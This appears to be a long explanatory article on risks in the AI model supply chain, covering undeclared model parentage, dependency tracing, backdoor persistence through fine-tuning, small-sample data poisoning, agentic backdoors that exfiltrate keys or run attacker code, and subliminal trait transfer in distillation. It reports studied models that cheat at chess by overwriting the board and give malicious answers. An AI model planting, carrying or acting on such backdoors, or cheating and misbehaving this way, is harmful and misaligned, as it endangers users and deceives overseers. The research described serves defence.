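All of these trees depend on an optional field that lists a model's parent. A blank field can mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that the uploader neglected or chose not to name its parent, and the record doesn't show which.

The size of the gap is uncertain. One hint is that 113,000 models use Qwen as a base while 200,000 repositories tag it, although a tag need not mean descent. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that, of 16,977 models with security warnings, 3,765 (22%) declared a parent. Some of the other 78% were no doubt originals, and models with security warnings may be worse documented than most, so the 78% does not measure the gap for the whole site.

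False claims of originality are rarer than blank fields, or at least harder to catch. In May 2024 a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama 3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and presented it as their own work. Users noticed that its structure and code nearly matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The Chinese developers then tested both models on ancient characters written on bamboo strips, which they had trained their own model to read using unpublished scans. Llama 3-V could also read the characters, and it made the same mistakes.

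The two students apologised publicly and withdrew the model. They said that their third team member had written the code and that they had failed to check its originality. Like the enzyme type that exposed HeLa contamination, the evidence was a rare trait that an independently developed model would not be expected to have. The copying was detected this way only because the true parent had an unusual skill and its developers were looking for signs of copying. Researchers have since developed more general ways to infer a model's parent from its weights or behaviour.

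### Dependencies that no family tree shows

A model trained from scratch can still depend heavily on other models. Developers now use existing models to write training examples, rewrite or filter web pages, read scanned documents, and grade the answers of the model in training. Family trees don't show these dependencies because they record only inherited weights.

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system for tracing such links, and divides the links into direct and indirect dependencies. A direct dependency affects the new model's training or weights. For example, another model may have written some of the training data, or a filter may have chosen which pages to keep. An indirect dependency shapes the developers' decisions but plays no part in training, as when they use another model to evaluate a trial version. Models that developers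 only cite or compare with their own do not count as dependencies.

ModSleuth starts from one release and gathers its official technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and announcements. An AI agent, Claude Code, extracts every mention of another model or dataset. The system then works out which exact artifact each mention refers to. This can be hard because a model may appear as "Olmo 3 32B" in a paper but as one particular version in the code. The system records a link only if it can attach a supporting passage from a source, and it passes to a human any conflicts it can't resolve. It then repeats the process on each model and dataset it has found, including those found in later rounds.

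The audit recovered 1,060 dependencies from four well-documented releases, in chains up to eight steps long. These are links, not distinct models, and some lead to datasets. In several cases, the original developers had not known about a dependency the audit found.

Olmo 3 shows how much a family tree can leave out. Its developers trained it from scratch, so it is the root of its own tree, and no count of Qwen's derivatives includes it. Yet the audit found hundreds of upstream artifacts behind it. One of them, Qwen3 32B, wrote some of the answers for Olmo 3's preference training and also served as a judge in its reinforcement learning. A bias in Qwen3 32B could therefore have entered Olmo 3 through the example answers, and the judge might then have given higher grades to answers that shared it.

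Other chains run through several steps. SmolLM3, a small language model, was trained partly on FineMath, a mathematics dataset. FineMath was built partly with a classifier trained using Llama, so SmolLM3 depends on Llama through the dataset and the classifier. The instruction data for DR Tulu, a model for research tasks, trace back to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another system, ScholarQA.

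The audit covers only what developers have disclosed, so Adhikesaven and colleagues call their graphs a lower bound. A secretive developer would appear to have few dependencies, and the researchers chose the four releases because they had plenty of public documents. They also had no complete list of true dependencies to check the system against. Filters and judges leave little or no trace in a model's weights, so comparing weights cannot reliably fill these gaps. Only experiments on distillation can settle the separate question of whether a fault in the upstream model passes through the data it wrote or selected.

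### Flagged models and their descendants

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to counting the descendants of models with known faults. They took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's security database, Insights DB, had flagged by January 2026. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025, so the flagged models are at most about 1.2% of those it examined.

"Vulnerable" has a specific meaning in this study, and it covers three kinds of threat:

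- Deserialization threats are malicious code inside a model file, which runs when someone loads the file.
- Backdoor threats are hidden changes to a model's architecture, the sequence of computations it performs, that produce harmful outputs on a trigger.
- Runtime threats are unsafe operations or hidden instructions that run while the model is in use.

None of these definitions covers a backdoor that a model learned from poisoned data and that exists only in the values of its weights. The news-sorting model that leaked its system prompt would be on the list only if something was also wrong with its file or architecture.

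Few of the 3,765 flagged models that declare a parent seem to have inherited their fault from it, since only 57 of the parents are flagged too. 136 flagged models have 419 fine-tuned descendants between them. Both counts depend on the same optional field as the family trees, so the true numbers are probably higher.

The 419 descendants of flagged models have not necessarily inherited a defect. One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, has 24 fine-tuned derivatives, and only some of them kept the unsafe file format. A developer who loads the model and saves the result in SafeTensors does not pass on any malicious code, although the code may already have run on that developer's machine. An altered architecture is more likely to survive, because fine-tuning normally changes the weights but not the sequence of computations.

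Most of the exposure came through software that uses the flagged models directly. Nguyen and colleagues found more than 21,000 references to them in the code of over 5,000 projects, as well as references in more than 1,200 applications on Hugging Face. The sentiment classifier alone appeared in 449 projects. None of the recurring code patterns they extracted included a step to verify where a model came from or make it safe to load. Some developers had turned off protections in the loading software.

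## Do backdoors and poisoned behaviour survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor but often doesn't remove it completely. In recent experiments, attack success rates after further training ranged from zero to nearly 100%, depending on how the attacker planted the backdoor, which model it was in and what the developer did afterwards. Multiplying the number of a base model's derivatives by a single survival rate therefore won't give a reliable count of affected models.

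The question became well known in 2024, when Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, a study of models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), the backdoor was still active after reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores the model's own outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Experiments since *Sleeper Agents* measure how much of the backdoor behaviour survives at each stage of training.

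### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

When a developer fine-tunes on clean data, the training examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, and any effect on the backdoor is unintended. A short calculation shows when that effect will be small.

Let L_T be the model's loss on triggered inputs, −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the hidden behaviour. A low L_T means a strong backdoor. The gradient of a loss lists how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Call the gradient of L_T g_T and the gradient of the clean training loss g_C. One clean training step moves the weights by −η g_C, where η is the learning rate. To first order, the loss on triggered inputs becomes

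L_T(after) ≈ L_T(before) − η (g_T · g_C).

The inner product g_T · g_C multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is negative, clean training raises the loss on triggered inputs and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor, and if it is near zero, the backdoor stays as it was.

Suppose a model has only two weights, g_T is (0, 2) and η is 0.01. The hidden behaviour starts with a probability of 95%, so L_T is 0.051. If the gradients stay constant for 100 steps, three different clean datasets give these results:

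| Clean gradient g_C | g_T · g_C | Change in L_T per step | Probability of the hidden behaviour after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | −2 | +0.02 | 13% |
| (3, −0.01) | −0.02 | +0.0002 | 93% |
| (3, 1) | +2 | −0.02 | Close to 100% |

The clean gradient is about the same size in all three cases, so the developer would see the model learn its new task at about the same pace in each. The developer could not tell from the training record which case applied.

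In the three coding models that Zhan and colleagues tested, the clean and triggered gradients opposed each other, as in the top row. The component of the clean gradient along the triggered one was −0.121 in the 3-billion-parameter model, −0.079 in the 7-billion model and −0.135 in the 30-billion model. The 7-billion model, where the opposition was weakest, later kept more of its backdoor than the other two. But it had also started with the strongest backdoor, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. Many backdoors could still belong in the middle row, because real models have billions of weights and clean examples may barely affect the ones that respond to a trigger.

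The approximation holds for one small step. The formula can explain why a backdoor might survive, but it can't predict how much of it will remain after thousands of steps, because both gradients change as the weights move.

### How much clean fine-tuning removed

Zhan and colleagues studied backdoors in agents that fix software. The trigger was a comment in a program's code, and the hidden behaviour was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker. They first trained each model to reproduce clean records of solved tasks (supervised fine-tuning) for 3,000 updates, then rewarded it for solving tasks (reinforcement learning) for 150 updates. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 triggered inputs.

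| Model size | Before clean training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. In a variant of the test that put the trigger early in the task, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, though with 100 inputs the increase could be due to chance.

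These results don't show that reinforcement learning can't remove a backdoor. That stage used a learning rate a hundred times lower than supervised fine-tuning did, and a twentieth as many updates, so the weights may have changed too little to affect the backdoor.

Another 3,100 updates on the original data also had little effect, lowering success in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20% to 17%. Zhan and colleagues then continued training from near that point in two separate runs. Success stayed at 16% in the run on the old data but fell to 2% in the run on records the model had not seen before. The gradient account plausibly explains this, because once a model fits its training examples closely, their gradient is small and repeating them changes little. But the run on new data was also longer, and its records came from failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not explain the whole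 difference.

The backdoor's survival also depended on seemingly minor choices, such as how the data was divided. In an earlier division, the attacker's and the developer's examples partly overlapped, and 40% of the backdoor's effect survived supervised fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model. With the stricter division, 8% survived in the 3-billion-parameter model. An attacker who expects the model to be fine-tuned can also prepare for it. A backdoor that the researchers refined before release still worked 74% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning.

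These backdoors weakened over time, unlike HeLa cells in a flask, so a derivative several generations from a poisoned base will often be safer than the base. This isn't guaranteed, because some kinds of training leave a backdoor untouched.

### How little poison is enough

Until recently, researchers described poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled. If an attack needs a fixed percentage, larger models should be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to supply more documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

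Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on up to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

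The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It did not make the model obey harmful requests, reveal secrets or run commands. The researchers chose this effect partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to follow instructions.

They tested survival with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The backdoor worked almost every time at first, but its success rate slowly fell as they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training data. One version weakened sooner than another but worked more often after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have reversed their ranking.

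Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data, so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

Other experiments make it doubtful that any fixed number of poisoned examples applies generally. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several small models on 156 clean examples and 31 poisoned ones meant to teach an agent to download malicious software after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded 90% of the time in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and never in a Qwen model with 4 billion. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a research post about a different fine-tuning attack, reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as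 mixing 4,000 with 6,000. On their own, those two results would also fit an attack that had already reached full strength at 2,000 poisoned examples.

### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a more dangerous backdoor through a whole training pipeline. The hidden behaviour was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer.

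The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary string, a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker's involvement.

The clean training had three stages. Supervised fine-tuning came first, then preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each triggered prompt and counted how many prompts produced the malicious command at least once. They also recorded the success rate of single attempts. These are the results for the 4-billion model, averaged over three training runs:

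| After | Ordinary string, 32 attempts | Ordinary string, one attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 48.7% | 13.1% | 2.2% |
| Preference training | 91.3% | 48.3% | 13.8% | 2.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor was much stronger after supervised fine-tuning than before it. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned the format for responding as an agent, so it rarely issues the command even if it has learned the association. Results after pretraining also varied widely between runs, from 1.3% to 85.0%, with an average of 30.2%. Someone who tested only the base model could easily have underestimated the danger.

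Preference training and reinforcement learning then changed little, perhaps because they updated the model far fewer times. The published settings imply about 11,000 updates in supervised fine-tuning, but only about 220 in preference training, with a learning rate one-fortieth as high, and about 60 in reinforcement learning.

The poison's survival through the supervised stage is more surprising, because that stage was longer than the one that removed most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors. Poison present throughout pretraining may be harder to remove than a backdoor added afterwards. But the two experiments also differed in their models, triggers, tasks and data, so comparing them can't establish this.

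The rare string was far less effective, succeeding in 1.8% of attempts, and its successes were concentrated on a few prompts. At least one of 32 attempts succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts, compared with about 44% if every prompt had the same chance of success. Repeating a failed prompt would therefore help an attacker less than the single-attempt rate suggests.

Larger models were more vulnerable. With the ordinary string, the final success rate within 32 attempts was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The 51.9% is an average of runs that ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. Li and colleagues found no steady trend with size for other attacks on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the pattern may be specific to this kind of poisoning.

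Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all three later training stages, they produced exactly the right command on 11.5% of test tasks, compared with 11.9% for the clean model. Without the trigger, they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

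This attack needed far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained about 500,000 poisoned documents. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number Souly and colleagues needed, the rare string succeeded on 1.4% of prompts within 32 attempts. Writing the same amount of poison in another style reduced the ordinary string's final success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%.

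### Erased, weakened, persistent or rerouted

An attack success rate measures only how often the original hidden behaviour still occurs. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) also recorded what happened when it did not. They planted one backdoor in an agent based on Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned a second backdoor into it with a different trigger and action. The second backdoor represented one that a defender might install to try to displace an unknown one.

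Each backdoor also made the agent announce that it had noticed its trigger, so the researchers could measure whether it recognised the trigger separately from whether it acted on it. They ran 115 experiments, but the second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them, which left 100 usable cases.

| Outcome for the first backdoor | Cases out of 100 | What the agent did when it met the first trigger |
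|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | Took the original action less than 5% of the time and mostly stopped announcing the trigger |
| Rerouted | 19 | Still announced the trigger, but took the original action 5% of the time or less |
| Persistent | 15 | Took the original action at least half the time |
| Partial survival | 10 | Fell between these limits |

In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the first trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. A tester who looked only for the original action would have declared these agents clean, even though the trigger still controlled them. The same thing happened in some of the cases counted as erased, so the 56% figure is probably slightly too high.

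The clearest pattern was that the first backdoor persisted only when the two triggers were of different types. When both were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages, the first backdoor was either erased or rerouted. Triggers of the same type shared a signal that a trigger was present, and the second round of training probably attached a new action to that signal. Beyond trigger type, neither the kind of task nor the choice between full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters reliably predicted the outcome.

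Backdoors were harder to erase when Huang and colleagues planted two to four together. Later training erased only 28 of 78, or 36%. The source of the poisoned examples also seemed to matter. The researchers replanted five of the most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but later training erased four of them. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor guide to its durability, though this test covered only five backdoors.

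These shares don't estimate how often a backdoor survives ordinary customisation, because the later training contained a backdoor of its own and all the experiments used one model. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left Zhan and colleagues' backdoors at 7% to 20%, which would count here as partial survival, the rarest of the four outcomes.

### Newer models and safety training

Some older attacks were less effective when Li and colleagues repeated them on open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. One type, which edits a backdoor directly into the weights, succeeded at most 40% of the time without any defence and failed completely on one model and task. Earlier researchers had reported that when they poisoned a model's training data in one or two languages, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time in others. Li and colleagues tried 24 combinations of model, method and language, and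 the backdoor did not spread to other languages in any of them.

It is too early to call newer models resistant. The earlier cross-language results came from larger models, including GPT-4o, and the effect grew with model size. The small models in the new tests may not connect their languages closely enough for a backdoor to pass from one to another. If so, the effect could return in larger models of the same generation.

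Li and colleagues also checked whether brief safety training removes a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. They trained each poisoned model on 50 examples of refusals and tested it on 50 harmful requests, with and without the trigger.

| Model | Harmful answers with trigger, before → after | Harmful answers without trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion, base | 84% → 86% | 78% → 70% |
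| Llama, 3 billion, base | 96% → 100% | 10% → 100% |
| Llama, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | 82% → 88% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, base | 64% → 72% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen, 4 billion, instruction-tuned | 56% → 6% | 0% → 0% |

The small increases in the trigger column are only one to four answers each and could be chance, but two other changes are too large to be chance. Safety training nearly removed the backdoor from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, and it left another model answering every harmful request with or without the trigger. A developer who had tested the treatment only on that Qwen model would have trusted it far too much.

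### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean examples to poisoned ones strengthened the poisoned behaviour. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with an obsolete name from an 1838 bird book. This rarely changed the model's behaviour beyond bird names. When they added 20,000 similar requests from other users, answered with current names, the model answered most of Michael's questions on unrelated subjects as if it were living in the 19th century, but rarely did so for anyone else.

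They found the same pattern with other kinds of poison:

| Poisoned examples | Unwanted result when the trigger is present | Poison alone | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolete bird names for Michael | A 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Number lists for Michael, from a model told to speak German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers that cheat on a task, under an instruction to pass the grading | Harmful or hostile answers to other questions | 6.7% | 15.7% |
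| Images of digits with a white patch, mislabelled as 7 | Other patched digits read as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Extra training time does not explain the German result. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, the model still never answered in German.

Their explanation is that clean examples teach the model to link the unwanted behaviour to the trigger instead of the task. Suppose the model's tendency towards the behaviour is a + b, where a comes from the task (naming a bird) and b from the trigger (the name Michael). The poisoned examples contain both, so they require a + b = 1. Training on these alone might settle on a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. An unrelated question from Michael would then score only 0.1, and the behaviour would hardly show. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger, so they require a = 0. Fitting both sets therefore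 requires b = 1, and any question from Michael now brings out the behaviour.

This works only if the clean data resembles the poisoned data. Unrelated instructions weakened the effect. The share of poisoned data also matters. In a set of 30,000 number lists, German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and disappeared when all or none were.

These experiments trained the model on clean and poisoned examples in the same run, so they don't show that clean fine-tuning would strengthen a backdoor already in a finished base model. But they show that checking datasets one at a time can miss a problem, since a developer could train a trial model on a suspect dataset, see nothing wrong, and then unknowingly create a backdoor by combining that dataset with a harmless one.

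### Faults that appear only after fine-tuning

A parent model can also pass every test because its fault is not yet active. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) built models that behaved normally until someone fine-tuned them on harmless data. One was a version of Phi-2, a small language model, with a hidden tendency to mention a fast-food brand. The brand appeared in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The input did not need to contain a trigger.

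After fine-tuning on one of the four datasets, a general collection of instructions, the brand appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. A more serious version of the fault affected safety. Before fine-tuning, a modified Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered harmful requests in 3.1% of attempts, slightly less often than the original model. After harmless fine-tuning, it did so in 55.5% to 94.7% of attempts, depending on the dataset. The same fine-tuning also made the original model less safe, but its rate reached only 11.0% to 42.7%.

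The 1% of HeLa cells that the standard identity test missed are a partial parallel. But those cells were in the flask from the start, and a more sensitive test could have found them. In Gloaguen and colleagues' models, the unwanted behaviour was almost absent before fine-tuning, so asking the parent model more questions would have revealed little. The modified Phi-2 scored lower on some benchmarks, such as 66.5% against 76.3% on a set of science questions, but a user without an unmodified copy for comparison would hardly notice. A developer who relies on the publisher's safety tests therefore has to repeat them on the fine-tuned model, because testing only the new task would miss the fault.

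A poisoned parent can also harm the developer who fine-tunes it by exposing the fine-tuning data. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, planted a backdoor in open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on data that stood in for a company's private records. The publisher of the poisoned parent could recover up to 76.3% of the 5,000 user queries in that data word for word, just by sending questions to the finished model. Under more favourable conditions the figure was 94.9%. None of the defences the researchers tried was satisfactory. A company that keeps its fine-tuned model off public repositories is still exposed if outsiders can use it, for example through a customer-service chatbot.

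## Do defects pass from teacher to student in distillation?

A student model can acquire a defect from its teacher without receiving any of the teacher's weights, sometimes from training data in which nobody can find a trace of the defect. A student that starts from the same model as its teacher can pick up a preference or a habit of cheating from lists of numbers the teacher generated, but most published backdoors nearly vanish in distillation. How much of a defect passes depends a lot on how closely the two models are related and on whether the student trains on the teacher's text or on its output probabilities.

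### Text or probabilities

In the first method, the teacher generates answers to a set of prompts, and the student learns to predict each token in them. The loss, L_text, is the pretraining loss computed on the teacher's answers.

In the second method, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token at every position. It does so by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

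L_prob = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)],

where v runs over all possible next tokens, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at position t. The divergence is zero if the two models agree on every token, and positive otherwise.

Suppose a teacher is continuing a list of numbers and gives 50% to 285, 30% to 574 and 20% to 384, while the student gives each a third. The divergence is 0.069, and training the student to minimise it lowers the student's probability for 574 from 33% to 30%. But if the student trains on the teacher's text and the teacher happens to write 574, the student's probability for 574 rises instead. Such errors average out only over many examples, so the student learns the teacher's probabilities much more slowly from text.

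Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found a skill that passed partly to a student trained on the teacher's probabilities but not to one trained on its text. They taught the teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that no student could already have. Students then trained on the teacher's word lists and its answers to everyday instructions, with all digits removed. The predictions of the student trained on probabilities explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. Those of the student trained on text explained none of it, although that student had learned to reply in the right format.

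### Traits passed through numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a trait from data with no visible connection to it. *Nature* published the full study in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

The researchers gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and asked this teacher to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls, and asked it for its favourite animal. As a control, they trained another copy on numbers from a teacher with no special preference.

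When GPT-4.1 was both teacher and student, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for controls, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Harmful behaviour passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave malicious answers, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from its lists. The students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. One told a user who was tired of a husband that "the best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science quoted in the title of its article. In another test, the malicious teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions with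 harmless reasoning. Students trained on these solutions became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed some meaningful references to the traits, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references by hand and with other models, and neither method reliably found any. Their tests with different students are stronger evidence against this explanation. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed its preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to a Qwen model, and a hidden reference to owls should have worked on both. The main exception between different models was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier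 version.

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students pick up a teacher's cheating in chess games against an opponent so strong that a model can win only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. They altered a Qwen teacher so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then trained copies of the original model on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists, using the teacher's probabilities. These students cheated in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of other teachers. Each student played only 64 games, but all three students trained on the cheating teacher's numbers cheated in at least half of them.

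A tester who looks only for the teacher's exact trait can underestimate what the student has inherited. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, cities or animals. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer, usually a related one, gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that loved emerald raised the student's preference for green more than for emerald. These gains are relative to the original model, so the answer that gained most was not always the one the student gave most often.

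### The shared-initialization theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student and teacher that start from identical weights. If the student takes one sufficiently small gradient step to imitate the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, that step cannot move it away from the teacher and in general moves it closer.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with squared error as the imitation loss, which Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, also use. Let the teacher's training move its weights by a small amount d, and let J be the matrix that records how fast each output changes as each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One step with learning rate η to reduce this difference moves the student's weights by

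s = η JᵀJd.

The inner product of the two movements shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the student cannot move the opposite way. It fails to move towards the teacher only if Jd is zero, which means that training did not change the teacher's outputs for that input. If d was a gradient step that gave the teacher a trait, the student's step also reduces the trait's loss, to first order, even though the student never trains on the trait.

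Suppose a model has two weights and the teacher's training moved them by (0.3, −0.1). On an unrelated input, the output rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight, so the teacher's output is 0.2 higher than the student's. With η = 0.5, the student's update raises both weights by 0.1. This moves the second weight away from the teacher's value, but the inner product of the student's and teacher's changes is 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, and the student's distance from the teacher falls from 0.32 to 0.28.

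If the teacher and student start from different weights, their outputs already differ for reasons unrelated to the trait. Correcting those differences can move the student in any direction, so the proof no longer applies. Transfer is still possible, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition, not a necessary one.

The theorem does not cover real training, which takes thousands of steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) therefore followed every training step of a small classifier of handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match the three spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% by chance.

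The imitation gradient and the gradient for classifying digits pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps, but their average cosine was only 0.0075 (1 means the same direction, 0 no relation). When the researchers removed this shared component from each step, the student imitated the teacher just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. So tiny pushes can add up over many steps. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) proves that the student gains the trait if the pushes towards it add up to more than all the other disturbances.

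The push weakens if the teacher has moved far from the common starting point, because J then no longer describes the difference well. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) report that students of small classical and quantum networks learned more as training moved the teacher further, and then less. A defect in one task also doesn't always pass to students that imitate the teacher only on another. Zhang and Chen gave teachers a defect that made them confuse trousers with sandals, and let students see only the teachers' outputs on handwritten digits. In a small ordinary network, students made the swap about 41% as often as their teachers, but in convolutional networks, a common design for images, the defect barely passed.

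### Transfer between unrelated models

Until recently, the evidence suggested that a developer could avoid subliminal learning by choosing a teacher from another model family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in October in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose developers released versions trained from different random weights or on different data. They gave teachers a favourite animal and trained students on numbers the teachers generated, using many training settings.

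The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, meaning the student assigned the animal a higher probability than any control student did. The gains are in percentage points over a matched control and cover only the successful runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
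| Pythia, different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, different random start and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Only the two same-model rows meet the theorem's assumption that the teacher and student start from the same weights. Two models that begin pretraining from the same random weights but read the data in a different order end up with different weights, so a teacher and a student made from them do not meet it. The theorem does not cover the results in the other rows, so they do not contradict it.

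Transfer between less closely related models is weak but real. In the fourth row, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 586. The typical gain was tiny, with a median of 0.8 points even among the successful fifth of runs. An experiment with a few runs per pair of models, like the original one, could easily have missed the effect.

Kinship therefore affects how much passes from teacher to student, but it isn't required. It is less clear which part of kinship matters. In Pythia, sharing the random starting weights helped far more than sharing the order of the data. In OLMo, models that shared a corpus but not their starting weights passed slightly more than models that shared only the weights. Cell lines don't help answer this question, because HeLa could overgrow a culture from any donor.

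A developer who trains a student on text from an unrelated teacher still takes a much smaller risk than one who uses a relative. Qwen is widespread, and a student built on a Qwen base and trained on a Qwen derivative's answers may well be learning from a close relative. Its users may never know, because the standard record has no label for distillation.

Sharing a base model did not consistently help a trait pass from teacher to student when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher provides its probabilities for each next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the teacher passed on more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model did.

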